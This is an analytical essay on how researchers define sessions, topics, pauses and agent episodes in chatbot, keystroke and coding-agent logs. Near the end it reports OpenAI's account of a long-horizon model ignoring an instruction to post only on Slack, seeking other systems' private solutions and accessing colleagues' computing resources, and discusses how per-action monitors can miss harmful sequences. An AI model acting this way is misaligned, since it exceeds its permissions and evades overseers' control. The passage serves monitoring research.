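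*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on an AI platform, tested the effect of giving the assistant a "relational" persona. The main analysis used a 30-minute threshold to separate sessions, and the researchers repeated it with longer thresholds. With a 60-minute threshold, the persona raised the number of sessions by 7.3% and total session time by 11.4%. With a 90-minute threshold, the increases were 7.1% and 10.7%. The number of chat rounds did not depend on the threshold, because the researchers could count rounds without defining a session.

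The results are stable partly because the same threshold applied to both groups, so most of its errors affected both alike. Two reports that use different thresholds can differ for that reason alone. In the AOL example, raising the threshold from 60 to 120 minutes reduces the number of breaks by 7%, about the same size as the increase in sessions caused by the persona.

Halfaker and colleagues' method could help developers choose a threshold for chat, but it needs actions that a person started and a reliable way to tell users apart. The travel app that sends 10,000 travellers' requests under one credential may never go an hour without a request, so even a very short threshold could produce a single session that never ends. Background requests and scheduled agent runs would also fill the valley between the two humps in the histogram of times between actions.

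The analyst also has to decide whether to measure a gap from the user's last message or from the end of the model's reply. Suppose a model takes 40 minutes to write a research report and the user answers five minutes after it finishes. The gap is 45 minutes if measured from the user's last message and five if measured from the end of the reply. Zakay and Feitelson (2013), in *On identifying user session boundaries in parallel workload logs*, describe a similar problem with supercomputers. Researchers had traditionally started a new session if more than about 20 minutes passed between the end of one job and the start of the next. If a job runs overnight and its owner submits another soon after it ends, this rule combines the evening and the morning into one session. A coding agent that keeps working while nobody is at the keyboard could have the same effect.

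### Splitting chats by topic

When a product doesn't provide usable threads, researchers have to create their own. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers in Sierra Leone used a WhatsApp chatbot that had no button for starting a new conversation. The researchers had a language model go through each teacher's messages in order and judge whether each one continued the current thread. They also started a new thread after any gap of more than 48 hours. By this method, 66% of queries started a new thread, so the average thread had about 1.5 queries.

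The model could not reopen a thread after closing it. A teacher who alternated between a lesson plan and a question about fractions would therefore start a new thread at every switch, even though there were only two subjects. This may have made conversations look shorter than they were.

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) handles interleaving by keeping several sessions open at once. It covers more than 14 million search requests from AI agents, which often send many requests in parallel. Two unrelated tasks can therefore produce searches a second apart, which a time gap cannot separate. For each network address, the researchers used meaning to match each new query to the open session it best continued, or started a new session if no match was good enough. They also limited the gap between queries to 10 minutes, rather than the usual 30, because agents work faster than people. Only 0.92%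 of the pairs that their classifier judged to be continuous had a longer gap, which supports the limit to the extent that the classifier was right. The researchers checked some of the resulting 3.97 million sessions by hand and found them generally coherent.

A simpler approach is to compare words. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) collected over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people who were paid to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories. In long chats, they kept neighbouring prompts together if the prompts shared an uncommon word, and split them if a longer prompt shared none. They made allowances for short prompts, since a request such as "make it shorter" doesn't identify the topic. This produced about 395,000 "subchats", averaging 2.8 prompts each.

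The study did not split chats of ten prompts or fewer into subchats. If someone asked about a mortgage and then about chest pain in the same short chat, the classifier would give the whole chat a single label of finance, health or other. The rule for splitting longer chats may also have affected the main result, because the study treated repeated requests as a sign that people were struggling to understand the answers. If someone repeated a request in completely different words, the rule could put the two attempts in separate subchats, and the analysis might miss the repetition.

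Language models can recognise a topic without matching words. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to split 815 threads from 105 participants, because a thread could cover several unrelated topics. In one case, the model split a thread at a message that was about a different device and did not refer back to the previous one.

*TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing why an assistant failed, uses both content and time to divide a conversation into segments. A new segment can start with a new question, a phrase such as "on a different topic", or a drop in the similarity between neighbouring turns to below about 0.6. If the user asks for clarification of the same topic within 30 seconds, *TRACE* keeps the follow-up with the original question. Dividing a long chat this way lets the system look for a separate cause when one answer goes wrong.

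These methods all depend on what counts as a new topic, and the models' instructions differ a lot. In *Twists and Turns* (2026), a paper on chatbots' long-term memory, each new hypothesis, experiment or result starts a new unit even if the subject is the same. With the prompt in *GRAVITY* (2026), another chatbot memory system, messages about the same subject go under one topic even when they come from different sessions. If a chemist discussed three experiments on one enzyme over a week, the instructions in *Twists and Turns* would produce at least three units, and those in *GRAVITY* one.

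*GRAVITY* also prompts the model to aim for 5 to 15 topics per conversation. This may be sensible for organising a chatbot's memory, but if an analyst used the same prompt to count the topics people discuss, the count would partly reflect that instruction.

*Def-DTS* (2025) has a model label what each message does, such as commenting, answering, developing the topic or introducing a different one. Only some of these labels count as a change of topic. Moving from pets in general to huskies is labelled as developing the topic, so it does not count. If a developer stored the labels, an analyst who later wanted narrower topics could also treat "developing the topic" as a boundary, without running the model again.

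An analyst can calculate sessions from times and account codes alone, which is useful because the text may no longer exist. To split chats by topic, a person or a model has to read the messages before the developer deletes them. If the developer deletes messages after 30 days, the analyst has about a month to decide what counts as a topic.

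## What keystroke logs show about defining units afterwards

Researchers who study writing use keystroke logging, which records every key a person presses and when. This lets them divide activity much more finely than chat logs allow. The log doesn't label pauses, bursts of fluent writing or the moment when drafting turns into revising, so researchers define these units afterwards. They still disagree about how to define them.

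### What the software stores

Chukharev-Hudilainen (2014), in *Pauses in spontaneous written communication*, built a web chat that recorded people's typing while teams of Russian speakers discussed quiz questions. One participant greeted the others with "Вечер!" ("Evening!"). The log of that message has eight events:

| Gap since previous key | Event | Text in the box |
|---|---|---|
| | Adds Д | Д |
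| 367 ms | Removes Д | |
| 343 ms | Adds В | В |
| 253 ms | Adds е | Ве |
| 284 ms | Adds ч | Веч |
| 243 ms | Adds е | Вече |
| 54 ms | Adds р | Вечер |
| 473 ms | Adds ! | Вечер! |

The other players saw only the finished message. An analyst with the log can also see the deleted Д and guess that the writer had meant to type "Добрый вечер" ("Good evening"). The software did not need to store the last column, because anyone can rebuild it from the events.

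Researchers cannot recover some details after the data are collected. Translog-II, a program many translation researchers use, measures a gap from one key press to the next, while other researchers measure it from the release of the first key to the press of the next. Suppose two presses are 550 ms apart and the writer holds the first key down for 100 ms. The gap is 550 ms by the first measure and 450 ms by the second, so with a 500 ms threshold it counts as a pause only by the first. Chukharev-Hudilainen's chat did not record when people released the keys, so nobody can apply the second measure to his data.

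### From two seconds to half a second

*Linguistic and Behavioral Alignment in Writing* (Vasylets and Marín, 2025) reviews research that links typing behaviour to units of language. It reports that the most common threshold for a pause in writing is two seconds. A typist is unlikely to need that long just to find the next key. But people may also think about what to write during shorter gaps. The length of their pauses also depends on their typing skill, their command of the language and whether they have dyslexia, so a two-second gap may mean different things for different writers.

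Chukharev-Hudilainen tried to derive a threshold from the data instead. He treated each gap as the time it takes to move the fingers plus the time a person hesitates over what to type. He modeled the movement time as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the hesitation time as an exponential distribution with mean τ. He fitted the model separately to each of 36 people, because they typed at different speeds and five people had written most of the messages. He left out edits and the gap before the first key of each message.

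The averages across writers were 99 ms for μ, 42 ms for σ and 268 ms for τ. Finger movements alone would almost never take longer than μ + 3σ, or about 224 ms. Chukharev-Hudilainen then added τ, because an ordinary gap already includes some hesitation:

pause threshold = μ + τ + 3σ ≈ 492 ms

He rounded this to 500 ms. The threshold marks a much longer hesitation than usual, and he did not claim that shorter gaps involve no thought. He also suggested that pauses longer than 1.2 seconds may reflect planning beyond the single event or situation the writer is describing.

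Under this model, the choice of threshold has an enormous effect on the number of pauses. For a writer with the average values, it predicts these counts:

| Threshold | Pauses per 10,000 gaps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2,266 |
| 1.2 seconds | 166 |
| 2 seconds | 8 |

The last figure is probably too low for real writing, because an exponential curve falls quickly and people also stop to read or answer the phone. Even allowing generously for that, a researcher who uses two seconds and one who uses half a second are studying very different sets of events.

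Critics of this kind of model object that its two parts may not match any real mental process, partly because a normal distribution allows negative times. Chukharev-Hudilainen answers that a negative gap could represent two letters typed in the wrong order. Under his model, 0.84% of gaps should be negative, but he estimated from the participants' typing errors that about 0.20% were. He considers these figures close enough to keep the interpretation, though a fourfold difference is weak support for it.

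The threshold ranged from 358 ms to 810 ms across the 36 writers, so a researcher who used 500 ms for everyone would overcount pauses for the slowest typist and miss some for the fastest.

### One sentence and three thresholds

Researchers use pauses to divide writing into bursts, which are stretches of text typed without interruption. In this invented record, somebody types "Sorry, I can't come on Friday". Nearly all the gaps between keystrokes are under 0.3 seconds, but there are 0.7 seconds between the comma and "I", 2.6 seconds before "can't" and 1.4 seconds before "on".

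| Threshold | Bursts | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Sorry, / I / can't come / on Friday | 1.5 words |
| 1.2 seconds | Sorry, I / can't come / on Friday | 2 words |
| 2 seconds | Sorry, I / can't come on Friday | 3 words |

Researchers often treat longer bursts as a sign of skill. Vasylets and Marín cite studies in which people wrote in longer bursts in their first language than in a second one. Here, raising the pause threshold from half a second to two seconds doubles the average burst length and makes the same writer look more fluent.

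The count also depends on what researchers treat as an interruption. If the writer had first typed "Monday" and immediately replaced it with "Friday", the pauses would be the same, but a researcher who ends a burst at every revision would count an extra burst.

Even the gap between two words can be defined in more than one way. The 0.7 seconds before "I" include a press of the space bar. If 0.3 seconds pass before the space and 0.4 seconds after it, a program that checks each gap separately finds no pause at the half-second threshold, but a program that adds the gaps together finds one. Two teams can therefore report the same threshold and still count different pauses.

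### Thresholds for each writer

One response is to give each writer a personal threshold, as Mehrzadi and Feitelson suggested for sessions. *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research* (Bandaru, Carl and Ren, April 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 478 sessions in ten language pairs. In each session, a person translated a text from scratch while software recorded their typing.

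The methods compare pauses with the translator's usual speed. Muñoz and Apfelthaler define a "respite", a short unintentional halt, as a gap longer than twice the median gap within a word, and a deliberate stop as a gap longer than three times the median gap before a new word. For a translator whose medians are 150 ms within words and 300 ms before them, a respite starts at 300 ms and a deliberate stop at 900 ms.

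A second method sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the median gap within a word. It is easy to calculate, but a few very long gaps can greatly raise the standard deviation, which may be why its thresholds varied most between sessions.

Bandaru and colleagues propose a third method, based on the idea that people write in chunks of about three words. If words average six characters, a chunk has 18 characters, so the method counts the longest 1/18 of the gaps between keystrokes (about 5.6%) as breaks. Like the percentile rule in *OPeRA*, this fixes the share of breaks in advance, so two people whose translations have the same average word length will have the same share, even if one hardly hesitates and the other is struggling. The researcher can still compare how long their breaks are.

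To check the methods, Bandaru and colleagues fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the gaps in each session, much as Halfaker and colleagues did for websites. Three groups fitted best, and they interpret these as fluent typing, short halts and deliberate stops. They then compared the boundary between short halts and deliberate stops with each method's threshold for a deliberate stop. The new method had the highest rank correlation with that boundary (0.68), followed by Muñoz and Apfelthaler's (0.57) and the standard deviation method (0.51). The boundary between fluent typing and short halts had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the respite threshold.

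These correlations show that a translator with a high threshold by one method tends to have a high one by another, but not that the methods identify the same pauses. For example, Muñoz and Apfelthaler's upper threshold is three times the median gap before a new word, so the threshold and the median correlate perfectly. Yet half of the gaps before new words are longer than the median, and far fewer are longer than the threshold.

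Bandaru and colleagues also had eye-tracking data from the sessions. They expected translators who looked at words longer to also pause longer, and found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. Muñoz and Apfelthaler's thresholds did slightly better than the new method on this test, so the best method depends on the test used. The study gives good reason to adjust thresholds to the writer, but it doesn't settle how long a pause should be.

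Some researchers avoid a cutoff by fitting a mixture model to each writer's gaps between keystrokes, then comparing the size of each group and its average gap length. This lets them use the short gaps that a threshold discards. They can fit separate models for gaps within words, between words and between sentences. But the groups are statistical, and finding three of them does not prove that there are three kinds of thinking.

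### Finding where revision begins

Phases of writing are longer than bursts and harder to define. The simplest method is to cut each session into three equal parts and call them the beginning, middle and end, regardless of what the writer was doing. In *Phase to Phase*, Conijn, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tried to find a more meaningful boundary, the moment when a writer finishes a first draft and starts revising it.

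Two researchers first marked the boundary by hand, using graphs of 88 sessions in which students simplified company reports. Their three criteria included the cursor returning to the top of the text. They initially agreed in 73% of cases. After discussing the disagreements, they added two criteria, longer pauses and less use of sources. Three researchers then applied all five criteria to 80 sessions from another project. All three agreed on 68% of the informative texts and 81% of the argumentative ones, and they settled the rest by discussion.

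An algorithm then looked for abrupt changes in five measures, one for each criterion. Cursor position was the most useful measure. When the algorithm could propose up to 20 changes per session, one of them matched the human boundary in 70% of the sessions where people had marked a boundary. Average pause length was nearly useless, with a match in at most 1.4% of sessions. Writers tend to pause longer when they revise, but they also pause to read sources or plan a sentence.

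Proposing 20 possible boundaries is much easier than choosing the right one. Conijn and colleagues used rules to remove unlikely candidates, which left an average of 4.8 per session, and then picked one. Their choice matched the human judgment exactly in 31% of sessions, was within 60 seconds of it in 49%, and was more than five minutes off in 27%. A random choice among the remaining candidates would have been exactly right roughly a quarter of the time at best, so the final rules added little. The researchers also developed the final rules on the sessions they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy could be lower on new sessions.

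Some of the errors have clear causes. The algorithm missed revision that ran from the end of the text towards the beginning, and it sometimes chose the second round of revision instead of the first. It also had trouble with sessions that had no revision phase. Human judges found 30 of these, and in 29 the algorithm still had at least one candidate boundary after the first filter. An analyst who uses a method like this to look for a boundary in every session will usually find one, even in sessions that have none.

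### New questions for old logs

Despite these problems, both studies show why researchers keep the original keystrokes. Conijn and colleagues reused data from two earlier projects, one on whether training in plain language changes how students revise, and the other a national study of how Dutch pupils write texts based on sources. Bandaru and colleagues took their sessions from the CRITT TPR-DB, a shared database of translation logs. They could compare pause thresholds because the database has the time of every key press, and add the eye-tracking test because earlier researchers had recorded where translators looked.

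A less detailed record would have made this impossible. Conijn and colleagues mention a study that used the versions Google Docs saved, one for each minute in which the author wrote something. Those versions can show how a text grew, but they are too far apart to reveal a two-second pause.

Old data also limit which questions researchers can answer. The students in Conijn and colleagues' two datasets made little use of sources, so the study was a poor test of whether source use can reveal the start of revision. A larger sample from the same projects would probably have had the same weakness.

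Reuse also makes it important to record which definition produced a unit. Bandaru and colleagues tested a "production unit break" that differs from the one Carl and other colleagues described under the same name in 2025. Version 3.0 of the database uses the new definition to divide sessions into units. Someone comparing unit counts from before and after the change could mistake the new definition's effect for a change in how people translate. They can recalculate both sets of counts from the keystrokes.

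### Names and typing rhythm

The keystroke times that make these logs so useful can also help identify the writer. Chukharev-Hudilainen's figures allow a rough estimate. For a writer with average values, the gaps between keystrokes have a standard deviation of about 271 ms, so the mean of 1,000 gaps has a standard error of about 9 ms if the gaps are independent. The standard deviation between writers' means is about 89 ms, assuming that finger speed and hesitation vary independently from person to person. A couple of hundred words may therefore be enough to tell many pairs of writers apart.

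A single average could not identify one person among thousands, but a log also contains the usual time between particular pairs of keys, the errors a person makes and how they correct them. Companies such as NeuroID and TypingDNA already use typing or mouse movements to recognise people, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*. Elsaghbini and colleagues could often recognise people from much coarser data, the times and domains of their website visits.

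Removing names from a keystroke log therefore does not make it anonymous. Replacing every letter with an "x" would hide the words but leave the typing rhythm. Rounding the times to the nearest second would remove most of the rhythm, but then nobody could apply a 500 ms threshold.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

This year Meta started collecting similar data from its US staff and contractors through the Model Capability Initiative, a tool for their work computers that it announced in April. According to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*, which relays reporting by Reuters and Business Insider, the tool recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and took periodic screenshots. It ran on an approved list of applications and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and the programming tool VS Code.

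Meta wanted to train AI agents to do office work. It told staff that its models still had trouble with basic actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts, and needed real examples. It promised to use the data only for training, not for evaluating anyone's performance.

When employees asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said they could not on a work laptop. Employees worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In May, Reuters reported that Meta was collecting more data than it had first described and storing it unencrypted.

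In early June, Meta let employees pause the tool for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to an internal memo seen by the BBC and described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). By then, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Hale (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption.

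The pause button would also make the log harder to analyse. If an employee switched off tracking for half an hour to fill in a tax form, the log would have a gap. Unless the tool recorded that tracking was off, an analyst could not tell the gap from a lunch break, and the usual inactivity threshold for web sessions could split one stretch of work into two sessions.

On 22 June, Meta said it would pause the programme, after an employee filed a high-priority security report because staff throughout the company could access the collected data. *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (Paul and Singh, Reuters) reported that the exposed material included private conversations, full prompts and information about employees' performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. An employee commented on the security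 report that thousands of staff had viewed personal tax and medical information on their work computers.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). By then the petition had over 1,800 signatures. Meta had not cancelled the programme, but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained how it used the data it had collected, or whether it trained any models on them.

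Reuters based its account of the exposure on internal documents, and Meta confirmed the pause and the investigation, so the main facts are fairly well established. Nobody has shown that an employee misused the data. But a promise to use a log only for training does not limit what people type while the software is running, or who can open the files afterwards.

### Applying the lessons to AI logs

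People who take part in keystroke studies usually know about the recording and agree to it, but their agreement can be minimal. Chukharev-Hudilainen's chat enrolled every user automatically through a clause in the sign-up agreement. Chatbot users may also type in details about other people, such as a colleague's medical history, and those people have not agreed to be recorded.

Keystroke studies also usually have one writer per log, which makes personal thresholds possible. If Anna and Ben share a chatbot account, a threshold based on their combined gaps may suit neither of them. A personal threshold also needs enough events from each user, and many users send only a few messages a month.

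Knowing the task makes phases easier to recognise. Conijn and colleagues could look for the end of a first draft because every participant was assigned to write a finished text. A developer seldom knows what a chatbot user is trying to finish, or whether the user has finished it elsewhere. The developer can still copy the first part of the study's method by having several people independently mark boundaries in a sample of logs. If they agree only 70% of the time, a figure that depends on exact boundaries will be unreliable however good the software is.

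Some of the measures can also be calculated only after the writer has finished. Conijn and colleagues, for example, compared the length of the text at each moment with its final length. An investigator can define the phases of an agent's work this way after an accident, but a monitor meant to stop the agent before an accident needs a definition that uses only what has happened so far.

The thresholds themselves do not carry over to agents. A long gap in typing suggests that a person is thinking, reading or doing something else. A 40-second gap between an agent's tool calls may come from a slow website, a queue for computing time or a set of software tests, and researchers cannot tell which from a log that records only when each call started.

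## Deciding where an agent's work begins and ends

The time between two tool calls is weak evidence of where an agent's work begins or ends, so analysts usually define agent episodes by software events, such as a user's message or the start of a run. They can choose from at least six units, and the count for the same job can differ depending on the unit.

### Six ways to count one job

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to repair a shop's checkout page. The agent makes 12 tool calls, one of which starts a subagent that makes 30 calls of its own. The user then asks for a change, which takes 8 more calls. The next day the user opens a new session, and the agent finishes the job in 5 calls.

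| Unit | Count | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 55 | One action and its result | What the action was part of |
| Turn | 3 | How long the agent worked before it stopped | Instructions from earlier turns |
| Trajectory | 3 | One agent's calls and results, in order | The work of agents it started |
| Session | 2 | The user's requests and corrections together | Work that continued in another session |
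| Tree of subagents | 2 | Delegated work, along with the agent that delegated it | Work connected only by a file or a message |
| Task | 1 | Whether the user got a working page | Other work going on at the same time |

A trajectory here is one agent's record within one session, so the subagent has its own trajectory. If the software kept the right identifiers, an analyst can count the first five units automatically. But software seldom records when a task starts or ends, so a person or a model has to read the log and judge.

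The units also don't always fit inside one another. The checkout job took two sessions, and if the user had also asked for a holiday banner in the first session, that session would have contained parts of two tasks.

### Single calls and whole sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers two settings, the public API and Claude Code. Companies that use the API design their own agents, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of their requests belong to the same run. It therefore used the smallest unit, the individual tool call, and had Claude separately assess each one in a random sample of 998,481. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could link its requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish.

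Claude read each API call together with the operator's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. But it could not see what the agent did next, or what the same agent did in separate conversations. Suppose one run deletes a file that has a backup, and another run later deletes the backup to save space. Each deletion may look harmless given the conversation before it, but together they destroy the file.

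Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and that 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. It estimates that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% may be too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it concluded that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. For example, a log may contain a human message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. However, some customers may review their agents' work in systems that Anthropic cannot see, and the figure would miss those reviews.

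Many of the riskiest-looking calls seemed to come from security tests. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place. Because the sample consists of calls, agents that make many calls have more weight. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, but the share of agents that write software may be different.

Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each Claude Code turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

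The figure rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were also trusting Claude with more ambitious work. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns doubles and none of the new ones is very long, the old 99.8th percentile becomes the new 99.9th, so the figure falls even if existing users change nothing.

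Turn length is also a rough measure of how much an agent does. If four subagents each work for eight minutes at the same time, a ten-minute turn contains at least 32 minutes of agent work. A faster model would do the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic also cautions against comparing turn lengths directly with METR's estimates of what agents can do, because METR measures how long a task would take a person.

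Anthropic used whole sessions to study how people supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December. This fall does not conflict with the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because it was measured in one group over time, and per session rather than per turn.

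Anthropic has since published a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. It could not have reported the number of sessions or people for the agents in its API sample, where it counted only tool calls.

### Sessions that stay open for a week

A session identifier alone does not show how long a session lasted. In *TraceLab* (June 2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues analysed logs of their own everyday work with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The logs cover 43 people, 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls over about eight months.

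They define a session as everything under one session identifier. The agent keeps its context throughout the session, including the conversation, the files it has read and the results of its tool calls. A request is much the same as a turn, running from one user input to the agent's final response. A step is one call to the model and any tool calls that result. Sessions averaged 9.2 requests, and requests averaged 10.8 tool calls. But the median session had only one request, and the top 1% of sessions had at least 137.

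If a user sends a correction while the agent is working, the software delivers it with the next tool result, so under Zhu and colleagues' definitions, the tool started that step. An analyst who measured human supervision by counting the steps users started would miss the correction.

The public version of the data has since grown to 665,453 steps. According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, the average session lasted 7.5 hours from first event to last, but the median was 4.3 minutes. The longest 1% lasted about 175 hours or more, which is over a week. Waiting for the user's next message took up 91.6% of all session time. This waiting is labeled "human thinking" on the website, although it includes nights and weekends. The model's output took 3.2% and its tools 5.1%.

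The researchers also calculated the averages with each wait capped at one hour, because providers rarely keep a fast-access copy of the conversation longer than that. The cap reduced the average session to 1.7 hours and the waiting share to 64.3%.

The same data show roughly how often a 30-minute threshold would split a session. According to SyFI TraceLab, about 90% of waits were shorter than 15 minutes and about 96% were shorter than an hour, so between about 4% and 10% were longer than 30 minutes. The average session had 6.8 hours of waiting and the average wait was 39.5 minutes, so there were about ten waits per session. A 30-minute threshold would therefore add about 0.4 to 1 break to the average session.

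Waits of up to an hour made up at most 11.6% of waiting time, or 47 minutes per session. With 37 minutes for the model and its tools, at most 84 of the original 450 minutes would remain inside sessions:

| For every 1,000 recorded sessions | Session identifier | 30-minute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 1,000 | About 1,400 to 2,000 |
| Total time inside sessions | 7,500 hours | At most about 1,400 hours |
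| Average length | 7.5 hours | About an hour or less |

These changes would affect some sessions more than others. SyFI TraceLab reports that at least half of the sessions consist of a single request. Those sessions have no waits at which to split them, so the extra sessions would come from the minority that people return to repeatedly.

The table also leaves out breaks during the agent's own work. Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time, and some ran for hours. If an agent starts a 40-minute set of software tests and the log has no other events until they finish, a 30-minute threshold puts the command in one session and its result in the next.

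The threshold is also a poor choice for checking whether the agent followed instructions. If a user says on Friday not to touch the customer database and resumes the conversation on Monday, the agent can still have Friday's instruction in its context, but the threshold would put the instruction and Monday's actions in different sessions.

Keeping the session whole can cause the opposite mistake, because the log may contain text that the agent can no longer read. When a conversation approaches the model's maximum length, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of sessions, usually in the middle of the agent's work. If the summary leaves out the instruction about the database, the agent may break it. An investigator needs to know where the summary replaced the original text to tell whether the agent ignored the instruction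 or no longer had it.

Zhu and colleagues had to infer these points. They looked for a sudden drop in the model's input of at least 64,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), close to the session's peak and without a quick recovery. This definition is reasonable, but it would miss a replacement in a shorter conversation.

The waiting times come from a small group of researchers and may not be typical of other workplaces. Outsiders can test other time thresholds on the public data, but they cannot use what people wrote to regroup the events by task, because the researchers removed the text of messages and tool results.

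### Sessions tied to code commits

Times and identifiers do not show what became of an agent's work. In programming, commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project's code, show part of it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public projects whose developers use Entire.io, a tool that logs coding agents, links their sessions to commits and records which lines the agent wrote. The dataset came out in April, and by September it had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

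Sessions and commits often do not match one to one. A session can lead to several commits, and several sessions can contribute to the same commit. Suppose an agent writes a login page in one session and rewrites half of it in another, and the developer saves everything in a single commit. If the page has a security flaw, we can't tell from the commit alone which session introduced it.

Baumann and colleagues could match lines of code to sessions unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions. Using only those sessions, they calculated that 59.4% of agent-written code survives. Leaving out the unclear cases avoids guesswork, but it probably favours simpler jobs that a developer finished in one sitting and saved straight away.

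For some questions the commit is a better unit than the session, because a flaw in the saved code is there whichever session produced it. Baumann and colleagues used a program to check the code for security flaws before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent had written at least 99% of the lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything.

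Tying sessions to commits also excludes sessions that produced no commit. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, Entire.io's log does not reach the public project. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9, and at 30% it would fall to 51.2. This gap could be serious for safety research, since a developer might abandon a session because the agent did something alarming.

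Turns are also hard to compare between studies. Claude Code's median turn was about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat* and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. Anthropic ends a turn when Claude stops to ask a question, whereas Baumann and colleagues end it only when the agent gives its response. That difference should make turns in *SWE-chat* longer, so something else must explain why they are shorter, perhaps the users or the kind of work. The different definitions do make it harder to compare how often the agent asks for help. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked a question in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, while Anthropic found that it asked questions more often than users interrupted it.

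Pooling datasets can also mix different definitions of a session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat* with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports people's chats with coding agents as text files. The researchers checked that no project name appeared in both sets, which reduces the risk of double counting. But an exported chat and a logged command-line session need not start and end at the same points. Because 72% of the pooled sessions come from SpecStory, any rate per session depends mostly on where SpecStory starts and ends a chat.

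### Acceptable steps and unacceptable sequences

Choosing too small a unit can hide a problem even when the log is complete. Suppose an agent saves a customer list in a shared folder while preparing a report. A week later, it makes the folder public so that a contractor can download a logo. The agent has permission for both actions, but together they publish the customer list. A monitor that checks each action separately could catch this only by flagging every folder that an agent makes public, and most of those would be harmless.

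OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Many existing controls for AI assistants check actions one at a time, blocking those that are forbidden and asking the user about those that are sensitive. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to it.

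In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the chat service the company uses. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it followed those instead. Coding agents routinely submit code to GitHub, so a monitor would need OpenAI's earlier instruction and the submission in the same unit to recognise the problem.

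In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable on its own even though the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had become worse at this during long runs.

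To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried to access other employees' computing resources without good reason.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The reruns also started from known failures, so they are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

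The case for judging longer sequences is still strong, because it depends on what a monitor would need to read, not on how well this one performed. The same reasoning applies across trajectories. If one agent saves the customer list to a folder and another makes the folder public, a monitor that reads each trajectory separately can miss the exposure, just as one that reads single actions can.

### Work that passes between runs

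Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. Entire.io records a subagent's own log only if the coding agent supports this. For other agents, an analyst might have only the main agent's request and the subagent's answer.

Subagents at least have a parent. Other connections are harder to follow, as this invented log shows:

| Event | Time | Agent | Session | Trace | What happened |
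|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 15:00 | A | S1 | T1 | Carla asks A to change a shop's payment page |
| 2 | Mon 15:04 | B | S1 | T1 | A starts subagent B to look at the tests |
| 3 | Mon 15:10 | B | S1 | T1 | B writes in a shared notes file that the payment tests are out of date |
| 4 | Tue 02:00 | C | S2 | T2 | A timer starts maintenance agent C |
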